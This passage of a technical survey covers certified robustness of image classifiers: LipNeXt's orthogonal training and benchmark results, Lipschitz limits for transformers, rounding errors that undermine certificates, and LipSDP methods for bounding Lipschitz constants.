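where η sets the size of the step. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, as in SOC, and so is a product of orthogonal matrices. In practice the optimizer is a version of Adam, which works with running averages of the gradient instead of its latest value.

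SOC exponentiates a layer's whole parameter matrix, while LipNeXt exponentiates only one training step, B = −ηA. Large networks need small steps, with learning rates around 0.001, so the first few terms of the series I + B + B²/2 + ⋯ are enough. Hu and colleagues stop after B²/2 if the Frobenius norm of B (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, after B³/6 if it is below 0.25, and after B⁴/24 if it is below 1. They compute the full exponential only for larger steps. Keeping the matrix orthogonal adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

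Stopping the series early causes a small error. If a step rotates a plane by an angle a, the shortest version of the series also multiplies lengths in that plane by √(1 + a⁴/4). With a Frobenius norm below 0.05, a is at most 0.035 and the excess is at most 0.00002%, but over 5,000 such steps it could add up to 0.1%. This error is in the unsafe direction because the layer would stretch distances. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the optimizer therefore computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

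A second stabilizer, Lookahead, normally averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging a rotation by θ with a rotation by −θ scales every vector by cos θ. LipNeXt instead adds up the small skew-symmetric steps since the earlier matrix, goes back to that matrix and applies half of the sum. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, certified accuracy fell from 73.2% to 72.4% without Lookahead and to 72.3% without the correction at the end of each epoch. The second figure is less trustworthy because its certificates assume exactly orthogonal matrices.

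### Shifts in place of convolutions

Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore moves information around the image in a cruder way. In each block, a quarter of the channels shift by one pixel, split equally between up, down, left and right, and the rest stay where they are. Pixels that leave at one edge return at the opposite one. The operation has no parameters, and it preserves length because it only rearranges numbers.

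A theorem motivates this choice. A single-channel convolution that wraps around the image edges preserves length exactly when its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The proof is short in one dimension. The columns of the convolution's matrix are shifted copies of the kernel, and they must be perpendicular for the convolution to preserve length. If the kernel has two or more nonzero entries, a copy can be shifted until its first nonzero entry lines up with the original's last. Only these two entries overlap, and their product is not zero, so the copies are not perpendicular. The kernel (1, 1)/√2 fails for this reason.

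The argument needs an image wide enough that the copies don't also overlap around the edge, and 2k − 1 pixels is enough for a kernel of width k. Hu and colleagues omit this condition from their theorem, which is false without it. On an image three pixels wide, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. The omission doesn't matter in practice for 3 × 3 kernels on normal images. More importantly, the theorem covers only convolutions that act on one channel at a time. Convolutions that also mix channels, such as BRONet's, can be orthogonal without being shifts.

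LipNeXt mixes the channels separately, with two orthogonal matrices R and M in each block:

Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here X holds the channel values at every pixel, p is a learned number for each position, S is the shift, b is the bias and σ is the activation. R mixes the channels before the shift and Rᵀ reverses the mixing afterwards, so that the shift doesn't always move the same channels. Multiplying M by Rᵀ in advance leaves two matrix multiplications per position. These matrices contain almost all of the parameters, about a billion across 32 blocks with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices each.

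Without any shift, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then preserves the original positions. Removing the position numbers p lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, since a network that treats the image's edges as joined has no other way to distinguish one part of the image from another.

The activation, β-Abs, replaces a share β of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the rest alone. Its slope is 1 or −1 except at zero, so it preserves length in the same local sense as sorting. MaxMin is the case β = ½ in rotated coordinates. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45° gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives

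(a + b + |a − b|)/2 and (a + b − |a − b|)/2,

which are the maximum and the minimum. What β-Abs adds is an adjustable amount of nonlinearity, and the gain is small: 73.2% with the default β = ¾, 72.7% with MaxMin.

After the last block, ℓ2 pooling replaces each channel with its Euclidean length over all positions. BRONet does the same over small patches. A vector's length can't change by more than the vector itself does, so the whole network keeps a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

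### CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images ("clean") and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, all in percent, for networks trained without generated images. SLL and Sandwich are layers derived from a semidefinite program.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
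| | SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| | LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236M | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| | LiResNet | 83M | 53.0 | 40.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 |
| | BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
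| | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 |
| | LiResNet | 83M | 40.9 | 26.2 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| | BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the smaller LipNeXt and BRONet, which are about the same size. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, so its design helps even without a larger model.

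At radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10, AOL's certified accuracy of 49.0% is higher than LipNeXt's 45.9%, though its clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Hu and colleagues call this the only exception, but SLL also beats LipNeXt, with 47.1%. Hu, Leino and colleagues list higher SLL results at this radius, 51.3% on CIFAR-10 and 23.3% on CIFAR-100, which would put SLL first on both datasets.

On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than the smaller one but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy kept rising and certified accuracy fell. This is robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images stops carrying over to new ones. The usual remedy is more training data, so they used the images that Hu, Leino and colleagues had generated with diffusion models.

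| Dataset, with generated images | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet, 2024 version | 83M | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |
| | BRONet | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| | LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet, 2024 version | 83M | 62.1 | 50.1 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
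| | BRONet | 68M | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 512M | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |

For the 256M LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, the generated images add 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. With these images, doubling the network's size improves every column, so the overfitting is gone, at least up to 512M. The 2024 LiResNet is still slightly ahead of LipNeXt on CIFAR-100 at 108/255. On Tiny-ImageNet at 36/255, LiResNet reached 37.0% with generated images, two points more than LipNeXt trained without them. LipNeXt leads on Tiny-ImageNet only if results that use generated data are excluded.

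The diffusion models learned only from each dataset's own training images. But an ordinary classifier, pre-trained on 940 million outside photographs, then discarded the 20% of generated images to which it gave the lowest confidence scores, so the results depend partly on outside data.

More data will not help indefinitely. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. The 4 million generated images are 80 times as many as the 50,000 originals, or just over six doublings, which should add about 30 points at that rate. LipNeXt gained 6 to 12 points. Either generated images help much less than new photographs, or the gain from each doubling shrinks as the training set grows.

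### ImageNet

Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radius 36/255, which is customary for Lipschitz networks, and radius 1, which is customary for randomized smoothing. The last column gives training time on one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
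| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 | 5.3 |
| LiResNet, 2024 version | 83M | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – | 10.5 |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 | 17.8 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt improves certified accuracy by 8.2 points and more than doubles clean accuracy, but the only model it is compared with there is a LiResNet with 51 million parameters. At 36/255, the 2B LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet without generated images but only 0.5 points ahead of BRONet with 2 million of them. The generated images therefore improved BRONet's certified accuracy almost as much as changing the architecture to LipNeXt and using 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points. Hu and colleagues did not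 train LipNeXt with generated images on ImageNet, which would be the obvious next experiment.

The 1B LipNeXt takes less time per epoch than BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. LipNeXt uses only matrix multiplications and shifts, so it can train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that graphics processors handle quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16 and needed 32-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers.

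Hu and colleagues trained additional networks on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to see how accuracy depends on depth and width. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 1.

| Blocks | Width 1,024 | 1,456 | 2,048 | 2,896 | 4,096 | 5,792 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | | | 22.4 | | | | 28.6 |
| 16 | | | 24.7 | | | 29.2 | |
| 32 | 22.9 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | | |
| 64 | | | 26.9 | 29.6 | | | |
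| 128 | | | 26.8 or 28.9 | | | | |

In the row for 32 blocks, each step to the right doubles the parameters and adds between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helps less. At width 2,048, going from 32 to 64 blocks adds 0.7 points, and 128 blocks seem to add nothing more. But the paper gives two results for the network with 128 blocks, 26.8% in the depth experiment and 28.9% in a comparison of billion-parameter networks. Either the two runs used different settings or results vary by about two points between runs, so the flattening with depth is uncertain. The finding that 32 blocks are best for a billion parameters is also uncertain, because their lead over 64 blocks is only 0.4 points.

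Certifying an image with the largest network takes only one forward pass, but that pass requires about 2 billion multiplications for every position in the network's feature map. Randomized smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, so researchers usually test it on at most 1,000 images. They also typically accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

### What scale buys

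Scale has almost closed the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt reaches 92.7%, compared with 94% for the ordinary classifier that Hu, Leino and colleagues used to filter their images. The gap is still wide on datasets with more classes. The same classifier reached 86% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on Tiny-ImageNet, around 22 and 34 points more than the best by-construction networks, although its pre-training gave it a large advantage. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 57.0% with 2 billion parameters, while a standard 50-layer residual network reaches about 76% with about 25 million, and the best ordinary models exceed 90%.

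Scaling alone looks like an inefficient way to close this gap. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. If every further doubling added another 0.9 points, certified accuracy would reach 50% at nearly 2 trillion parameters.

The certified changes are also very small. An ImageNet picture of the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. A change of ℓ2 size 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by less than a tenth of one brightness step out of 255, and a change of size 1 alters each by only about two thirds of a step. An attacker can make the change visible by concentrating it on a few pixels, but these radii fall far short of covering everything people would regard as the same picture.

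No deterministic method published since January 2026 appears to have beaten LipNeXt's ImageNet figures. In October, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still named Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the leading methods against ℓ2 changes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 for a Lipschitz network with random noise inside it, and gains over LOT and SLL on several datasets, including ImageNet. This network is hard to compare with LipNeXt, because LOT and SLL date from 2022 and 2023 and LipNeXt has no published CIFAR-10 result at that radius.

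### Transformers with a Lipschitz limit

Most large models today are transformers, which might seem a more natural route to scale than shifts. The obstacle is attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input (tokens). Each token receives a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of tokens, so the operation becomes more sensitive as its inputs grow. Take three tokens with the values x, s and −s, and set all learned weights to 1. The output for the first token is the average of the three values with weights proportional to exp(x²), exp(xs) and exp(−xs). At x = 0 its slope is

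(1 + 2s²)/3,

which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. No single constant works for every input, which is why *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes standard attention as not globally Lipschitz on unbounded domains.

If the inputs are bounded, a finite Lipschitz constant exists, but it can be very large. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained language models with limits on their weight matrices throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate has to use the bound, and dividing a margin by 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius too small to be useful. The limits also allowed the models to train stably without layer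 normalization and similar aids.

Other researchers change attention itself. Brau and colleagues describe two such methods. One compares tokens by distance instead of by dot product, but its Lipschitz bound worsens as the input gets longer. The other, LipsFormer, replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz counterpart. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipShiFT* (2025) avoided attention a year before LipNeXt did, replacing it in a vision transformer with a shift that has no parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

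### Rounding errors

These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but a network run in rounded arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that the slack in a Lipschitz certificate doesn't always absorb these small errors.

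He tested a certifier that he, Tobler and Syeda had formally verified and that computes with exact fractions, so any error had to come from the network's own arithmetic. For three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, he found pairs of inputs that the network classified differently although the certifier had declared the first one safe. The two inputs were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart with 32-bit numbers, and between 0.0004 and 0.009 apart with 16-bit numbers. At radii used in practice, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search around the test images found no false certificates for the normally trained 32-bit networks.

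An attacker who supplies the network, however, can exploit rounding to produce false certificates. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost perfectly cancel, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases small differences between scores. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an ordinary 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

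His repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and makes the margin cover the rounding errors as well. For every rival class, it requires

margin − L·r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself, r is the radius, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image and E₂ bounds it anywhere within the radius. The bounds come from working through the network layer by layer. The error that enters a layer grows by at most about the layer's spectral norm, and the layer then adds new rounding errors of its own. A proof assistant checked the theory, though not the Python program that applies it.

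The computed spectral norms must not be too small either. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches the true values from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After repeating this n times, it takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with n square roots. The Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm, and the square roots shrink the overestimate. For a matrix with 512 equal singular values, the Frobenius norm is initially 22.6 times the spectral norm, but after 12 rounds the estimate is less than 0.1% too large. By running this in 64-bit arithmetic and tracking the rounding errors, Murray cut the computation for the CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. After that, a certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

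On MNIST, the repair lowers certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, at radius 0.141, it lowers it from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if the certifier also measures the actual errors against a 64-bit copy of the network. The CIFAR-10 drop is large mainly because the inputs are long relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the input's length, while the L·r term grows with the radius. The ratio of length to radius is 207 for CIFAR-10. It is 35 for a network of the same architecture that classifies handwritten characters, where certified accuracy drops by about one point. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture and is therefore about seven times as long, so the ratio at the same radius would be around 1,400.

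LipNeXt is especially exposed to rounding error because it is trained at low precision. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A 32-block LipNeXt contains 64 orthogonal matrices in sequence. If rounding raised the norm of each by just 0.1%, the product bound would be about 1.07, and every certified radius would be about 7% too large. Murray's certifier can't yet check LipNeXt for such errors, because it covers only dense ReLU networks and rejects any layer whose width times the relative rounding error reaches 1. In pure bfloat16, the relative rounding error is up to 1/256, so width times error would be about 23 for the widest LipNeXt. Graphics processors usually sum the terms of a matrix multiplication at higher precision, but Murray leaves that case to future work.

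Post-hoc verifiers have the same problem. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and several others as assuming exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Complete verifiers are in one respect more vulnerable because they have no slack, so an attacker can look for inputs that lie almost exactly at the certified distance from the boundary. A few post-hoc tools account for rounding, and Murray compared his certifier with the most scalable of them, ERAN, which uses bound propagation. ERAN had the easier task of verifying only a box of ℓ∞ changes that fits inside the ℓ2 ball. On CIFAR-10 it certified 41.26% in exact arithmetic, more than the Lipschitz certifier's 35.95%. With a lenient allowance for 32-bit rounding, ERAN certified 3.00%, compared with 27.52% for the Lipschitz certifier.

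## LipSDP applied to trained networks

The most direct way to enlarge a trained network's certified radii is to keep the margin formula and find a smaller valid L. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) does this with LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds the global Lipschitz constant. The program runs once per network, and each later certificate takes one forward pass, as it does for a network whose Lipschitz bound holds by construction.

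### From slopes to a matrix condition

Suppose the input of a neuron changes by u and its output by a. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease and never have a slope above 1, so a has the same sign as u (or is zero) and is no larger in size. One quadratic inequality expresses both facts:

a(u − a) ≥ 0.

Take again the network f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), which has a product bound of 5.10 and a true constant of 1. Let d be the change in x, and let a and b be the changes in the outputs of the two ReLUs. Then

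a(3d − a) ≥ 0 and b(2d − b) ≥ 0,

and the network's output changes by a − b. LipSDP looks for the smallest number ρ for which some nonnegative multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ satisfy

ρd² − (a − b)² − 2λ₁a(3d − a) − 2λ₂b(2d − b) ≥ 0

for all numbers d, a and b. For changes that the network can actually produce, neither of the last two products is negative, so the inequality implies (a − b)² ≤ ρd². The square root of ρ is therefore a Lipschitz bound.

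The inequality must hold even for combinations of d, a and b that the network cannot produce. This makes the bound looser, but it also makes the problem solvable. A quadratic expression is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Here the matrix has the rows (ρ, −3λ₁, −2λ₂), (−3λ₁, 2λ₁ − 1, 1) and (−2λ₂, 1, 2λ₂ − 1). With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1.5 and ρ = 9, the expression equals

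(3d − a − b)² + b²,

which is never negative, so 3 is a valid bound. No other multipliers can improve on it, because a = 3d and b = 0 satisfy both slope inequalities and change the output by 3d.

The matrix entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so this is a semidefinite program and a solver can find its global minimum. For a network with one hidden layer, weight matrices W₁ and W₂, and a diagonal matrix T of multipliers, the matrix has diagonal blocks ρI and 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ and off-diagonal blocks −TW₁ and its transpose. For a deeper network, the matrix has one row for each input value and one for each hidden neuron. Its only nonzero blocks are on the diagonal or connect neighbouring layers.

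### What the bound leaves out

The product bound assumes only that |a| ≤ |u|, which the absolute value function also satisfies. With the same weights as before, |3x| − |2x − 10| has a slope of 5 between x = 0 and x = 5, so no method that relies on this assumption alone can certify a constant below 5. LipSDP certifies a constant of 3 because it also uses the fact that the activations never decrease.

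LipSDP's bound is never worse than the product bound, because some choice of multipliers satisfies the matrix condition and reproduces the product bound exactly. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) gives one such choice. Rewriting ReLU(3x) as ReLU(3000x)/1000 raises the product bound to about 3,000 but leaves LipSDP's bound at 3, because dividing λ₁ by a million cancels the change.

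The gap between 3 and the true constant of 1 arises mainly because LipSDP ignores the biases. They cancel when one run of the network is subtracted from another, so they do not appear in the matrix, and LipSDP gives the same bound for every choice of biases. The bound is exact for ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 10), which has a slope of 3 between x = 0 and x = 5, where only the first ReLU is on. In the original network both ReLUs switch on at x = 0, so the first is never on without the second, but the slope inequalities do not exclude that case.

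Sometimes LipSDP does not improve on the product bound. The network ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero everywhere because its outer neuron is dead, but both bounds are 10⁶. Adding a bias of 10⁶ to the outer neuron produces a network with a slope of −10⁶ between x = 0 and x = 1, and LipSDP gives both networks the same bound.

A method that uses the biases has to keep track of the neurons' values in both runs instead of only the differences, which roughly doubles the number of variables. It could then add inequalities that hold for ReLUs but not for every nondecreasing activation. Let p = ReLU(3x) and q = ReLU(2x). Then

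p(p − 3x) = 0, q(q − 2x) = 0, p(q − 2x) ≥ 0 and q(p − 3x) ≥ 0.

Together these force q = 2p/3, so one ReLU cannot be on while the other is off.

A remedy that takes less computation is to bound the constant only over a limited set of inputs. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron's input is always positive over that set, its slope is 1, and if the input is always negative, the slope is 0. For positive x, both ReLUs in the small network have slope 1 and the bound falls from 3 to 1. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) applies this idea to a network that predicts the state of an electricity grid, and cites earlier reports that restricting the inputs makes the bounds much tighter. The resulting constant is local, so certifying an image requires slope limits for the region around it, and a single computation per network is no longer enough.

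### The original experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on networks with five hidden layers that classified more than 97% of MNIST digits correctly. LipSDP's bounds were lower than those of two earlier methods and, according to the paper, almost equal to the true constants. The paper plots the bounds but doesn't list their values.

The second claim is doubtful. Their reference value is the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which is the Lipschitz constant the network would have without its activations. They call this a lower bound on the true constant, but for a ReLU network that is guaranteed only if some input switches on all the neurons at once. In the dead-neuron example, the reference value is 10⁶ and the true constant is 0. The reference value is always a lower limit for LipSDP's bound, because that bound has to hold for every choice of biases, and some choice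 would switch on all the neurons near some input. The plots therefore suggest that LipSDP is close to the best possible bound that ignores biases, but they don't show how close it is to the actual network's constant.

In *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a single class score for three small MNIST networks. They also estimate the constant from below, using the largest gradient norm at 500,000 random inputs.

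| Hidden layers | Product bound | LipSDP | Steepest sampled gradient | LipSDP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 neurons | 9.31 | 4.82 | 1.57 | 55 s |
| 1 × 512 neurons | 9.27 | 4.87 | 1.51 | 215 s |
| 2 × 512 neurons | 17.29 | 7.43 | 2.03 | 649 s |

LipSDP's bound is lower than the product bound by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3. It is still 3.1 to 3.7 times the sampled gradient, but 500,000 points are very few in 784 dimensions, so the true constants may be much closer to LipSDP's bounds than the sampled gradients are.

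LipSDP's running time rises steeply with network width. In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory, it took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with a hidden layer of 3,000.

### Three variants, one of them unsound

Fazlyab and colleagues described three versions of LipSDP, including LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, so the solver has fewer variables, and in their experiments it ran 1.4 to 6 times as fast. The loss of accuracy can be small. In the two-neuron network, the best common multiplier is about 1.2, and it gives a bound of 3.05 instead of 3.

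The third version, LipSDP-Network, adds an inequality for every pair of neurons and was supposed to be the most accurate. For two neurons whose inputs change by u and v and whose outputs change by a and b, the added inequality is

(a − b)((u − v) − (a − b)) ≥ 0.

This is false in general. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both neurons' inputs change by the same amount, so u − v = 0 and the inequality becomes −(a − b)² ≥ 0. That would mean a = b, so the output could never change, and LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number as a Lipschitz bound.

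The error is in the proof of the lemma behind the extra inequalities. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for two neurons' values within a single run, because both neurons use the same activation function. It then wrongly applies that inequality to changes between two runs. How much a ReLU's output changes depends on where its input starts, so the same input change can pass through a ReLU that is on and have no effect on one that is off. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) disproved the lemma with a network that approximates a cosine. The network's true Lipschitz constant is about 1, but LipSDP-Network again accepts arbitrarily small bounds.

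Later work uses only diagonal multiplier matrices, and "LipSDP" now usually means LipSDP-Neuron. Luo and colleagues still refer to the original lemma in their 2026 survey, so anyone implementing the method from the literature should check that the multiplier matrix is diagonal.

### Splitting the program into smaller ones

Fazlyab and colleagues scaled LipSDP by cutting a network into pieces, bounding each piece and multiplying the bounds. Using pieces five layers deep, they bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each in 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying the bounds misses any cancellation between pieces, and cutting after every layer would give the product bound.

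*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) avoids this loss with a method called Chordal-LipSDP. Most of the matrix is zero because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. Chordal-LipSDP uses this pattern to replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, and its speed advantage grows with depth. Wide layers remain a problem, and Wang and colleagues report that such methods still could not handle practical CIFAR-10 networks.

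Convolutions require especially heavy computation because the original LipSDP treats each one as a huge fully connected layer. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) uses the convolutions' structure instead, treating the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system and processing them one by one. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (Sulehman and Mu, 2024) divides large blocks of convolutions into smaller ones, both by layer and by width.

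ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani, also works through the network one layer at a time. It summarizes all the earlier layers in a matrix M, starting with the identity. In Syed and Hu's notation, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers for a layer with weights W, the update is

M ← 2Λ − ΛWM⁻¹WᵀΛ.

After the last hidden layer, the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of VM⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is the output layer's weight matrix. The standard version of ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer to choose Λ. ECLipsE-Fast needs no solver, because it sets Λ to the identity divided by the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.

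In the two-neuron network, W is the column (3, 2), so the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ is 13 and Λ = I/13. The final formula gives 13.5, and its square root is the Lipschitz bound, 3.67. This bound lies between LipSDP's 3 and the product bound of 5.10, and it takes almost no computation.

Syed and Hu point out that ECLipsE-Fast computes each Λ without using information from later layers. In one of their improvements, they multiply Λ by a constant c between 0 and 2 and try several values. For the two-neuron network, c = 1.3 lowers the bound to 3.27, and the best c, about 1.67, lowers it to 3.05. They also derive three other formulas for Λ, two of which replace the eigenvalue computation with row sums of a matrix, and keep the smallest result.

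The gains on larger networks are modest. On MNIST networks with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, the best new bound was 3% to 8% below ECLipsE-Fast's, falling from 18.79 to 17.32 for the narrowest network. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 74.57 to 67.64. The largest networks tested had random weights and 100 layers of 160 neurons, or 16,000 neurons. The best formula differed between the trained and random networks, and setting c = 1.3 improved the bounds on MNIST but worsened them on the random networks. Syed and Hu do not list LipSDP's values for the same networks, so the remaining gap to LipSDP is unclear.

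### First-order solvers and ImageNet

Standard solvers for semidefinite programs run out of memory long before networks reach practical size. For a small convolutional MNIST network, whose matrix has 4,021 rows, LipSDP failed on a server with 528 GB. LipDiff, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, replaces the matrix condition with a penalty and minimizes

ζ + p · max(0, largest eigenvalue of C),

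where ζ is twice the Lipschitz bound and C is a rearranged version of LipSDP's matrix that should have no positive eigenvalue. Ordinary gradient descent on a graphics processor can minimize this expression.

Choosing p is difficult because, if it is too small, the minimum lies at a point that violates the condition, and the result is not a valid bound. Wang and colleagues derive a large enough value from the weights, using the fact that a neuron's output cannot change by more than the norm of its incoming weights times the change in the previous layer's output. With this p, the minimum equals LipSDP's exact optimum, and the user can stop the minimization at any time and still have a valid upper bound.

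Gradient descent also needs a good starting point. LipDiff starts from multipliers that reproduce the product bound, so it can only improve on that bound. For the convolutional MNIST network, the product bound was 24.79. LipDiff reached 14.76 from this starting point, while the same number of steps from a random start gave 2,202. With exact eigenvalues, LipDiff reached 13.08 in about nine minutes.

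Wang and colleagues ran LipDiff on a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, 1.3 million parameters and 80% accuracy. It lowered the Lipschitz bound on one class score from 35.45 to 14.82 in 46 minutes, using 60 GB of memory. The version with exact eigenvalues had reached only 18.52 when they stopped it after ten hours.

They also applied LipDiff to AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, which they had to split into parts. For the final three fully connected layers, the bound on one class score fell from 67.77 to 22.41. For the last three convolutional layers, the matrix has 140,609 rows and would take about 158 GB to store in full, and the bound fell only from 2,886.73 to 2,354.77. Multiplying the bounds for the two parts gives about 52,800, a reduction of 73%, but this excludes the first two convolutional layers.

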